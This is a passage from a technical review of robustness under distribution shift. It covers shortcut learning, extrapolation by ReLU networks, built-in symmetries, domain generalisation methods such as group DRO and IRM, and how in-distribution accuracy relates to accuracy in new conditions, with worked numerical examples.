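The log-odds calculation assumes that a model combines its cues in the best possible way. In practice, how much a trained network relies on a cue also depends on how easily the network can learn it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper analyzes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), common components that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When two cues are equally predictive, these networks rely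 more on the more available one. Purely linear networks do not have this bias.

A network can learn a shortcut even when its inputs contain a perfect cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a task in which the label is determined by whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label in nearly every training example. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, those examples produce only small corrections to its parameters, and it makes little progress on learning the relationship between the first two inputs. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and 0% where it does not, even with enough data to learn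 that relationship if the shortcut were absent.

The proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the pair too, but keeps the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise proves that an idealised network learns a strong and frequent spurious cue faster early in training.

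The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending someone the labels of N images in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then supplies whatever further information the receiver needs to recover the labels:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

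A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but if it is more accurate, it needs fewer bits for each label. In the second cow example, the shape rule (97% accurate) needs about 0.19 bits per label and the background rule (95% accurate) about 0.29. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The shape rule then needs fewer bits in total only if the collection has more than about 11,000 images. In the first cow example, where the shape is right only 80% of the time, the shape rule would need more bits in total for any number of images.

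Marty and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. With more training data, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. In another version of the task, the images carried small watermarks that depended on their source. The watermarks were complicated to learn but predicted the label better than shape did. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks, a cue that would fail on images from a new source. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But the cues in these artificial images were easy to separate, and Marty and colleagues expect less clear-cut switches in real data.

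Different networks can also learn different cues from the same data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared Transformers, the type of network used in most large language models, with simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons. The Transformers coped better with cues that often disagreed with the label, but they had trouble learning complex cues, even highly predictive ones. The simpler networks learned these complex cues better as the amount of data grew. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the type of network may not explain the whole difference.

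Training settings alone can have a large effect on how much a model relies on spurious correlations. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Networks trained with high learning rates relied less on spurious cues in a range of tasks, including Waterbirds and a version of the stars and moons. So someone who finds a spurious correlation in the training data cannot be sure how heavily the finished model relies on it.

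### Outside the range of the training data

A model can also fail without any misleading cue, because the new inputs are larger or smaller than any in its training data. A ReLU network's output is made up of straight pieces, and within the range of its training data it can fit a curve closely by joining many short ones. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that outside this range, the output almost immediately becomes a straight line in any direction away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero). Xu and colleagues also proved, for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, that the slope approaches a constant.

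Suppose a network learns to predict a car's braking distance from its speed, and the true distance in metres is 0.005 times the square of the speed in km/h. The training data stop at 50 km/h, where the distance is 12.5 metres, and the network fits them perfectly. Beyond that speed, its predictions follow a straight line, rising by 0.5 metres for each additional km/h, which is the slope of the true curve at 50 km/h.

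| Speed | True braking distance | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 55 km/h | 15.1 m | 15.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 50.0 m | 37.5 m |
| 150 km/h | 112.5 m | 62.5 m |

The training range ends at 50 km/h. The prediction at 55 km/h is wrong by only about 12 centimetres, but at 100 km/h, a car that relied on the prediction would start to brake 12.5 metres too late. Tests at speeds up to 50 km/h would not reveal the problem.

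Some quantities follow a straight line exactly, such as the distance a car travels during a one-second delay before braking. That distance is proportional to speed, so continuing the line to 150 km/h would still give the correct answer. Xu and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a ReLU network given enough data learns a linear relationship correctly everywhere, provided that the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when one input never varied, or when some inputs were always negative.

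They suggest that this may be another reason why spurious correlations do harm. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of animal and background, so the condition for correct extrapolation does not hold.

Whether a network works correctly beyond its training data also depends on its units and number of layers. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with units that square their input, a two-layer network could correctly extend a squared relationship beyond its training data, but a four-layer network of the same units could not, because stacking more of them produces powers higher than the square.

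## Why a system may keep working: robustness by design

Engineers can build a system to suit its task, as the two-layer network of squaring units suited a squared relationship. They can choose a structure, training method or control scheme that keeps performance steady under some class of changes, including changes that nobody has tested. Each choice protects only against particular changes.

### Symmetry

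Many tasks have a symmetry, meaning that a certain change to the input should either leave the answer unchanged or change it in a known way. If a pedestrian stands further to the left in an image, the correct label is still "pedestrian", and a box drawn around her should move left by the same distance. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) defines both cases for image shifts. A function f is invariant to a transformation T if f(Tx) = f(x), so shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if f(Tx) = T f(x), so shifting the input shifts the output equally.

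Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, get equivariance by repeating one small calculation at every position. Suppose a row of eight pixels contains one bright pixel with a value of 5, and the rest are 0. A detector for isolated bright spots doubles each pixel, subtracts its two neighbours and replaces any negative result with 0. If the bright pixel is in position 4, the output is 10 in position 4 and 0 elsewhere. If the bright pixel moves to position 5, the 10 moves with it. The outputs add up to 10 in both cases, so their sum is invariant. The detector needs no training example with a bright pixel in position 5.

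Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network that convolves at every position and then adds up the results gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, whether or not the pattern resembles the training data. But if such a network mistakes an otter for a beaver in one part of the image, it will do so in every part. The invariance must also suit the task, since a network that is invariant to mirror reflection cannot tell a left-turn arrow from a right-turn arrow.

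Most real convolutional networks lack this guarantee because they save computation by downsampling, for example by keeping only every second value. In the row of pixels, that is enough to break the invariance:

| | Bright pixel in position 4 | Bright pixel in position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector's output** | 0 0 0 10 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 10 0 0 0 |
| **Total of all eight values** | 10 | 10 |
| **Total of positions 2, 4, 6 and 8** | 10 | 0 |
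| **The same total after blurring** | 5 | 5 |

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 photographs by a single pixel, a change no person would notice. Five widely used networks changed their answers for 5% to 14% of the photographs when the researchers cropped them in the usual way, and for 11% to 29% when they shrank them and placed them in a black frame. Another network downsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so it is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

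The last row of the table shows a partial fix. Before discarding every second value, the network replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added similar blurring to several standard networks and found that they became more stable and more accurate. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead chooses which values to keep by size rather than position, and reaches perfect consistency under whole-pixel shifts.

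Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a Transformer for images so that it would also cope with shifts of a fraction of a pixel. They compared three versions of the same network:

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy under the most harmful shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Values kept by size | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
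| Redesigned | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

The redesign removes almost all the harm from shifts but requires more computation. In these tests, pixels that left one edge of the image reappeared at the opposite edge. When a real camera moves, new scenery comes into view, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. Invariance to shifts also does not help a network handle fog.

### Varied training

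Developers who cannot build a symmetry into a network can try to teach it the symmetry through data augmentation, which means training it on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as a way to remove features, because a feature that the alterations scramble does not help the model predict.

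In the previous section's example of cows and camels, the best rule followed the background and ignored the animal's shape. Suppose the developers paste every animal onto grass and onto sand equally often. The background then matches the label half the time, so its weight falls to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the best rule follows the shape. The model's accuracy on the original photographs drops from 95% to 80%, but it stays at 80% however the backgrounds change.

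The developers needed to know that the background was the problem. Delzer and Bender had the most consistent success with a method that looks for such problems in the trained model. It generates slightly altered images that change the model's answer, which can show that the model relies on the wrong feature. It then adds corrected examples to the training data.

Augmentation may also help a network only on inputs that resemble its training data. Azulay and Weiss tested networks trained on randomly positioned crops. These networks had seen many shifted images, yet a one-pixel shift could still change their answers. Azulay and Weiss conclude that the networks had learned to ignore shifts only in images very similar to typical training images, whereas a network that never downsamples ignores shifts in any image.

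Domain randomisation applies the same idea to simulators. A simulated robot never behaves exactly like the real one, so engineers randomly vary the simulator's properties, hoping that reality will fall within the range. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained controllers for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. The task was to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it. The researchers varied friction, the size and weight of objects, sensor noise and other properties, then ran ten trials of each controller on the real hand. The controller trained with all the variation made a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with 2 for the one trained without variation in physical properties and 0 for the one trained without any variation.

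The controller with full variation had never trained on a real hand, so the result shows transfer to a new condition. Performance was uneven, with individual trials ranging from 1 turn to 50. Web-scale pretraining also relies on variety, but gets it from the internet instead of a simulator.

### Objectives that seek stability

Another approach keeps the training examples as they are and changes what the algorithm minimises. It usually requires data from several sources, such as hospitals. Let R_e(f) be the average loss of model f on source e. With equal amounts of data from each source, ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the sum of these losses.

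Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises the loss on the worst group:

min_f max_g R_g(f)

Here g can be a source or any other group of cases, such as waterbirds on land. Suppose 90% of the training cases come from hospital A and 10% from hospital B. One model has an error of 2% at A and 20% at B, and another has 8% at A and 9% at B. ERM would select the first because its average error is lower (3.8% against 8.1%). Group DRO would select the second because its worst error is 9%, compared with 20% for the first. The second model's error is guaranteed to be at most 9% at any new hospital whose patients are a mixture of the same two groups. The guarantee does not apply if the new hospital has a third kind of patient.

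Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed in 2019, splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. It requires one classifier to be the best possible for every source at once:

min_{Φ,w} Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_{w′} R_e(w′∘Φ) for every e

A standard test is Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images coloured red or green. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses a version in which a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape indicates the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 90% of the first half of the training images, 60% of the second half, and only 10% of the test images.

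The best weight for shape is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both halves of the training data. The best weight for colour is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the first half and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in the second. No single classifier that uses colour is best for both halves, so IRM's constraint excludes colour from the representation. The remaining rule, based on shape, is 75% accurate on the test images, whereas a rule based on colour would be 10% accurate. But if colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both halves, the constraint would not have excluded it.

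### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several sources and generalising to a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the reported gains came partly from unequal comparisons, so they built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks to compare empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods, giving each method the same network architecture, augmentation and number of tuning attempts.

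ERM matched the specialised methods. None of them beat its average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Four of the methods show the pattern (CORAL, the most accurate of the nine on average, makes the features from different domains statistically alike):

| Method | Average over all seven collections | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, with settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
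| ERM | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

The last column shows that IRM could do much better than ERM on the problem its inventors designed it for, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the method's settings using labelled images from the hidden domain. When they used images from the training domains instead, the advantage disappeared. A developer facing a truly unseen condition would also have to choose settings using only the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also wrote that some of the collections did not reflect realistic situations, and that their results did not rule out better methods.

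Later work has mostly confirmed their finding, with exceptions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that a better-tuned version of ERM outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed. It also proves that ERM on pooled data is not the best approach when the same input can have different labels in different domains and the model can use information about the input's domain.

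Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the specialised methods' gains over ERM as marginal. That is fair for recognising sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates the gains elsewhere. The best method beat ERM by four to six points on videos from unfamiliar kitchens, depending on the inputs, and scored 78.2% to ERM's 69.9% in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions.

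But the best method varied from task to task, and one that did best in several of the kitchen comparisons came last on the motors. A network trained directly on the new operating conditions diagnosed 99.9% of the faults, so even the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on models that use a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs. Twelve alternative training objectives rarely gave consistent improvements over empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method of minimising average error on the training data. Changing the network's structure gave the clearest gains of any single measure, and combining measures often did better still. When the phone moved to a new position on the body, choosing a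 model using the training data captured only 26% of the improvement available from choosing one using the new data.

### Hiding a shift from a detector

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a label for the source of each training example, which is hard to provide when conditions change gradually, as daylight does and as conditions often do. Majumdar's deceptive risk minimisation requires only that the training data be kept in the order they were collected. The idea is that if an observer who sees only a model's internal features cannot tell that conditions changed, those features probably leave out whatever was changing.

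The observer is a program that bets against the hypothesis that all the features come from one fixed distribution. If they do, the program's winnings are unlikely to grow large. If the distribution shifts, it can win more and more. Majumdar therefore trains the model to minimise

average loss + λ · (average winnings of the detector)

where λ sets the importance of the second term. The model must find features that are useful for the task but give the detector nothing to bet on.

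On Colored MNIST, the method did about as well as IRM, without information about where in the data the colours changed. Majumdar also tested it on a simulated robot that learned from 300 demonstrations to put a block in a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl varied slightly during training and much more in the test. The robot failed badly under the new colours after ordinary training but kept working with the new method.

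These are small experiments with shifts that Majumdar constructed, and the method can be sensitive to its settings. In an artificial task where the highest achievable test accuracy was 75%, average accuracy ranged from 51% to 72% as Majumdar varied the settings one at a time. The robot's training scenes varied only in their blue and green components, so in principle a model could keep the detector from picking up those changes and still fail when the amount of red changed. A detector may also be too weak to pick up a shift that matters.

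### Feedback

A system that can measure the result of its actions has another form of protection, because it can correct an error without having learned what caused it. Suppose a car's speed settles at

v = g·u − d

where u is the throttle setting, g is the speed that each unit of throttle adds, and d is the speed lost to hills and wind. On the flat roads where engineers developed the system, g = 1 and d = 0, so a throttle setting of 100 gives 100 km/h. On a hill that costs 20 km/h, a car with this fixed setting drives at 80 km/h for as long as the hill lasts.

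A controller with feedback measures the speed every second and adds half of the shortfall to the throttle setting. On the hill, the speed rises from 80 km/h to 90, 95 and 97.5, and approaches 100. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − 0.5g), where g is the speed gained per unit of throttle. This factor does not depend on d, the speed lost to the hill, so the controller corrects for any steady hill or headwind, although nobody trained or tested it on one. It also works with a different engine if g is between 0 and 4, because the error still shrinks.

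If g is above 4, each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, so the speed swings more and more widely. If the speedometer reads 10 km/h too high, the car settles at 90 km/h. On a very steep hill, the engine may not have enough power. Feedback also takes time, and a driver who brakes too late for a pedestrian has no time left to correct the mistake. Finally, feedback needs a measurement of the error, and a model that reads a single X-ray is not told whether its answer was right.

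OpenAI's robot hand also used feedback, with its controllers receiving regular measurements of the block and the fingertips. But the controller trained without random variation received the same measurements, and its median was zero successful turns. It could detect errors but had not learned corrections that worked on the real hand.

### Drifting to a default answer

A model that cannot give the right answer in a new condition may still fail predictably. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs tended to move towards a constant, which was often close to the single output that would give the lowest average loss if used for every training input. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, that output is the share of each class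 in the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and usually adds a learned constant. Unfamiliar inputs matched the weights less well, so they produced weaker signals in the later layers, and the constants came to dominate the output.

When a network's predictions drift towards a default on unfamiliar inputs, whether this is safe depends on what the default makes the system do. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a system earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake and got 0 for declining to answer. There were ten equally common classes, so a blind guess was worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. On unfamiliar images, its predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining,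 so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier drifted towards a probability of 10% for each class, but it still had to pick one. The two systems scored about the same on familiar images, but the network that predicted points did much better on unfamiliar ones.

The same default can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. Suppose 10% of the patients in a pneumonia model's training data had the disease, so its output for a patient's very unfamiliar X-ray drifts towards 10%. A hospital that sends everyone with a predicted risk above 5% to a specialist will refer the patient, but one with a 30% cut-off will send the patient home.

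Engineers cannot count on predictions drifting to a constant. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they do not know exactly when the drift occurs. The predictions of the braking-distance network in the previous section kept rising in a straight line. This may be because that network received a larger number than any in its training data, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly studied images and text with unfamiliar patterns. Their theory covers only inputs of limited size.

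### Wider coverage or something more

A sceptic could object that varied training only widens the training data until it covers the new condition, without making the system generalise beyond that data. On this view, the robot hand worked because the simulator's random variation happened to include something close to the real hand.

In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies that combined machine learning with knowledge of physics to detect faults in machines or predict when they would fail. Their findings support the objection, although researchers in this field often claim to overcome it. Many of the studies reported better generalisation, but most of the evidence came from held-out conditions within the range of the training data. Braun and colleagues call true out-of-distribution generalisation "largely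 unsubstantiated" in this literature.

Claims of better generalisation were especially common in studies that used physics to simulate extra training data. A model trained on this extra data may beat an ordinary one simply because its training covered more conditions, so a fair comparison would give both models the same simulated data. Braun and colleagues also found a study that had fitted its physical formulas to the complete dataset before setting aside the test cases, which leaked test information into the model.

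The objection is right about where much of the robustness comes from, and it means that success within the simulated range is no evidence of success outside it. The robustness is still useful, because a simulator can cover conditions for which nobody has real data.

The objection does not apply to robustness that comes from a symmetry or a physical law. The bright-spot detector works in position 5 because it performs the same calculation there, not because anyone widened its training data. The braking-distance problem shows the same for a physical law. Above 50 km/h, the ordinary network's predictions fell further and further short. Suppose engineers instead build in the law that braking distance is proportional to the square of speed:

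distance = c · speed²

The model now has to learn only c. A single accurate measurement, 12.5 metres at 50 km/h, gives c = 0.005, and the model then correctly predicts 50 metres at 100 km/h.

Braun and colleagues call a constraint hard when the model cannot represent any relationship that breaks a given physical law. Many of the studies they reviewed instead used soft constraints, which add a penalty to the loss when a prediction breaks the law. A soft constraint makes violations less likely but does not exclude them, and when networks are trained to satisfy physical equations, the training often checks the equations only at selected points. Braun and colleagues also cite three studies in which physical constraints helped a model make accurate predictions in regions with little data.

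A hard constraint is only as useful as the law it enforces. If ice cuts the tyres' grip to a quarter, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but the formula still predicts 12.5. Its predictions follow the squared law but are too short at every speed. Braun and colleagues warn of this kind of failure when a model includes only part of the physics. Engineers could extend the formula to ice by making c depend on grip, but the car would then need to measure the grip before braking.

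## Whether results in familiar conditions predict results in new ones

Developers usually know how accurate a model is on held-out cases from its training distribution. If that score also predicted accuracy in new conditions, it could partly replace testing there. The mathematical bounds described earlier allow almost any relation between the two scores, so researchers have tested many models in both kinds of conditions to see how the scores are related.

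### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. For each distribution shift, they trained models on the same familiar data but varied the architecture, random seed, training method, number of examples and length of training. They then tested each model on an in-distribution (ID) test set and an out-of-distribution (OOD) one, and plotted the model as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

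For many shifts, the points lie very close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | New condition | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
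| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, with networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, with networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

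On the first of these shifts, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, lay on the same line as the networks. Training a network for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, only moved it along the line.

The lines are straight only after a rescaling called the probit transform. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where raw percentages have little room to rise.

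### Why accuracy falls by a predictable amount

Most of the lines that Miller and colleagues found lie below the diagonal where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy equals in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which means that models usually did worse in the new conditions. Accuracy can drop sharply even though the size of the drop is predictable.

They show how this can happen with a simplified mathematical model. The cases with each label form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre, and a linear classifier draws a flat boundary between the two clouds. The classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from a centre to the boundary, divided by the spread of the cloud. The new condition multiplies the separation between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the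 direction that any given classifier uses, so the push hardly matters. For every such classifier,

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

Suppose the centres move 30% closer together and the spread stays the same, so α/γ = 0.7.

| ID accuracy | On the probit scale | Multiplied by 0.7 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 75.8% |
| 90.0% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 97.7% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 91.9% |

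The shift makes the task harder for every classifier, but it doesn't change their order.

Miller and colleagues found evidence of two causes for the drop in accuracy on the re-collected CIFAR-10 photographs. They took networks trained on ImageNet and used them to classify CIFAR-10 images without further training, so nothing in the networks' training favoured the original test set. The line relating accuracy on the two test sets moved closer to the diagonal, where the accuracies are equal, which suggests that training on the familiar data causes part of the drop. The line was still below the diagonal, so the new photographs are probably also somewhat harder for current methods, though humans do about equally well on both sets.

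### Effective robustness

Researchers can use a line to separate a model's general skill from any special resistance to a shift. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure of this resistance in 2020, called effective robustness. It is the model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

The line in the table above predicts an OOD accuracy of 81.5% for a model with an ID accuracy of 90%. If the model actually scores 85% OOD, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.5 percentage points. A model with an ID accuracy of 97.7% and an OOD accuracy of 91.9% is exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero, but it is still the better choice for the new condition because it makes fewer mistakes there. Effective robustness helps researchers tell whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general. Some pretrained models have positive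 effective robustness on some tasks but stay on the line on others.

### Camelyon17 and other exceptions

Miller and colleagues also reported shifts in which ID accuracy and accuracy in the new condition did not fall close to a line. In the most striking case, Camelyon17, models look for tumour tissue in microscope images from breast-cancer patients. The new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. An ID accuracy of 95% was almost no help in predicting a model's accuracy at this hospital, which ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% among models with that score.

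Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slides and resemble each other, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this similarity with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, out-of-distribution scores became more variable.

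The mathematical model suggests that the line may also fail when the shift changes the shape of the data clouds, not just their size. Ordinary random noise changes their shape because it spreads the data equally in all directions, including those in which real images hardly vary. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line's R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

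### Inverse correlations

An ID score can also be misleading if models with higher ID scores do worse in the new condition. The earlier example of cows and camels shows when to expect this. In the training photographs, the animal's shape indicates the right label 80% of the time, and the background does so 95% of the time. Suppose models differ only in how often they follow the background instead of the shape.

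| How often the model follows the background | Familiar condition (background right 95% of the time) | Mild shift (85%) | Severe shift (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| In half of the photographs | 87.5% | 82.5% | 65% |
| Always | 95% | 85% | 50% |

Under the mild shift, models that rely on the background lose accuracy but still outperform models that rely on the shape, so in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are positively correlated. The correlation becomes negative, as it does under the severe shift, when the background is less reliable than the shape, which here means correct less than 80% of the time.

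Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed in their random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of a single network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. ID accuracy varied only slightly between them, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that trains 24 versions at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. The scores of these versions varied much more, which made the trade-off obvious. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy often rose to a peak and then fell.

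A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off, which Teney and colleagues attribute to the choice of models. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the data and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar scores in familiar conditions and widely differing scores in new ones.

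They also found negative correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, using well-known training methods without the diversity penalty. On Waterbirds and a collection of research papers from different years, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different stages of training. Developers who use ID accuracy to decide when to stop training would therefore often miss the best model for the new condition. Waterbirds is a deliberately severe case, because its makers built the misleading backgrounds into it. The results show that the trade-off occurs, but six datasets are too few to establish how common it is.

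### Memorised mistakes

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the correlation. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, including the mistakes. A network can fit a camel labelled "cow" only by using an irrelevant detail that distinguishes it from the correctly labelled camels. The more mislabelled examples the network memorises, the more such details affect its answers. This may do little harm in the familiar condition, where the details vary at random, but if a new condition changes many of them at once, their effects can add up and change the answer. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, assuming that the shift tends to move irrelevant features in the opposite direction to the weights the classifier has learned for them.

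They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label, and corrupted each training label with a probability of 50%. Among networks that memorised all the labels, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Without the corrupted labels, the two accuracies rose together, even though the region was still spuriously correlated with the label. They also rose together, though the relationship was weaker, when networks trained on corrupted labels did not memorise them all, for example because training stopped early.

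In a simulation with linear classifiers, adding examples always raised in-distribution accuracy, but it lowered out-of-distribution accuracy if some labels were wrong, because a larger dataset contains more mistakes to memorise. The satellite experiment used an extreme corruption rate of 50%, so it shows how out-of-distribution accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, rather than what typically happens. On the same task, the two can rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on how developers train their models.

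### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

Some researchers have taken accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious correlations seldom do harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that most of the test collections with a line are misspecified, meaning that they cannot measure what researchers use them to measure. A collection can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation only if that correlation changes enough to do harm. An earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, specifies that the correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak. In the cow example, only the severe shift meets this condition.

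Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears under their conditions. They then examined the leading collections and found that most still had the line. (Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" almost in reverse, for training that improves ID accuracy at the expense of OOD accuracy.)

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. It would still do well at any hospital whose X-rays include many treated patients, so adding such hospitals to the test would not expose the problem.

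This argument is also another possible explanation for why specialised training methods did no better than ordinary training on DomainBed. If the spurious correlations in a collection don't change in a harmful way, a method that removes them has no advantage. This is consistent with the better results that invariant risk minimisation could achieve on Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label does reverse.

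Accuracies in familiar and new conditions can fall on a rising line even when shortcuts in a collection do harm, because the pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. Suppose every model follows the background in half of the photographs, but the models' accuracy at recognising shapes ranges from 70% to 90%. In the familiar condition, their overall accuracy ranges from 82.5% to 92.5%. If the background then becomes uninformative, it ranges from 60% to 70%. The points lie on a straight rising line, but every model loses 22.5 points because of the shortcut. A negative correlation appears only if the models differ enough in how much they use the shortcut.

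Whether a collection is "misspecified" also depends on what it is used for. Researchers cannot use a collection in which the shortcut still works to find out whether a model relies on it. But if the collection's new hospital or camera is typical, it can still give a fair indication of how models will do at similar hospitals or with similar cameras.

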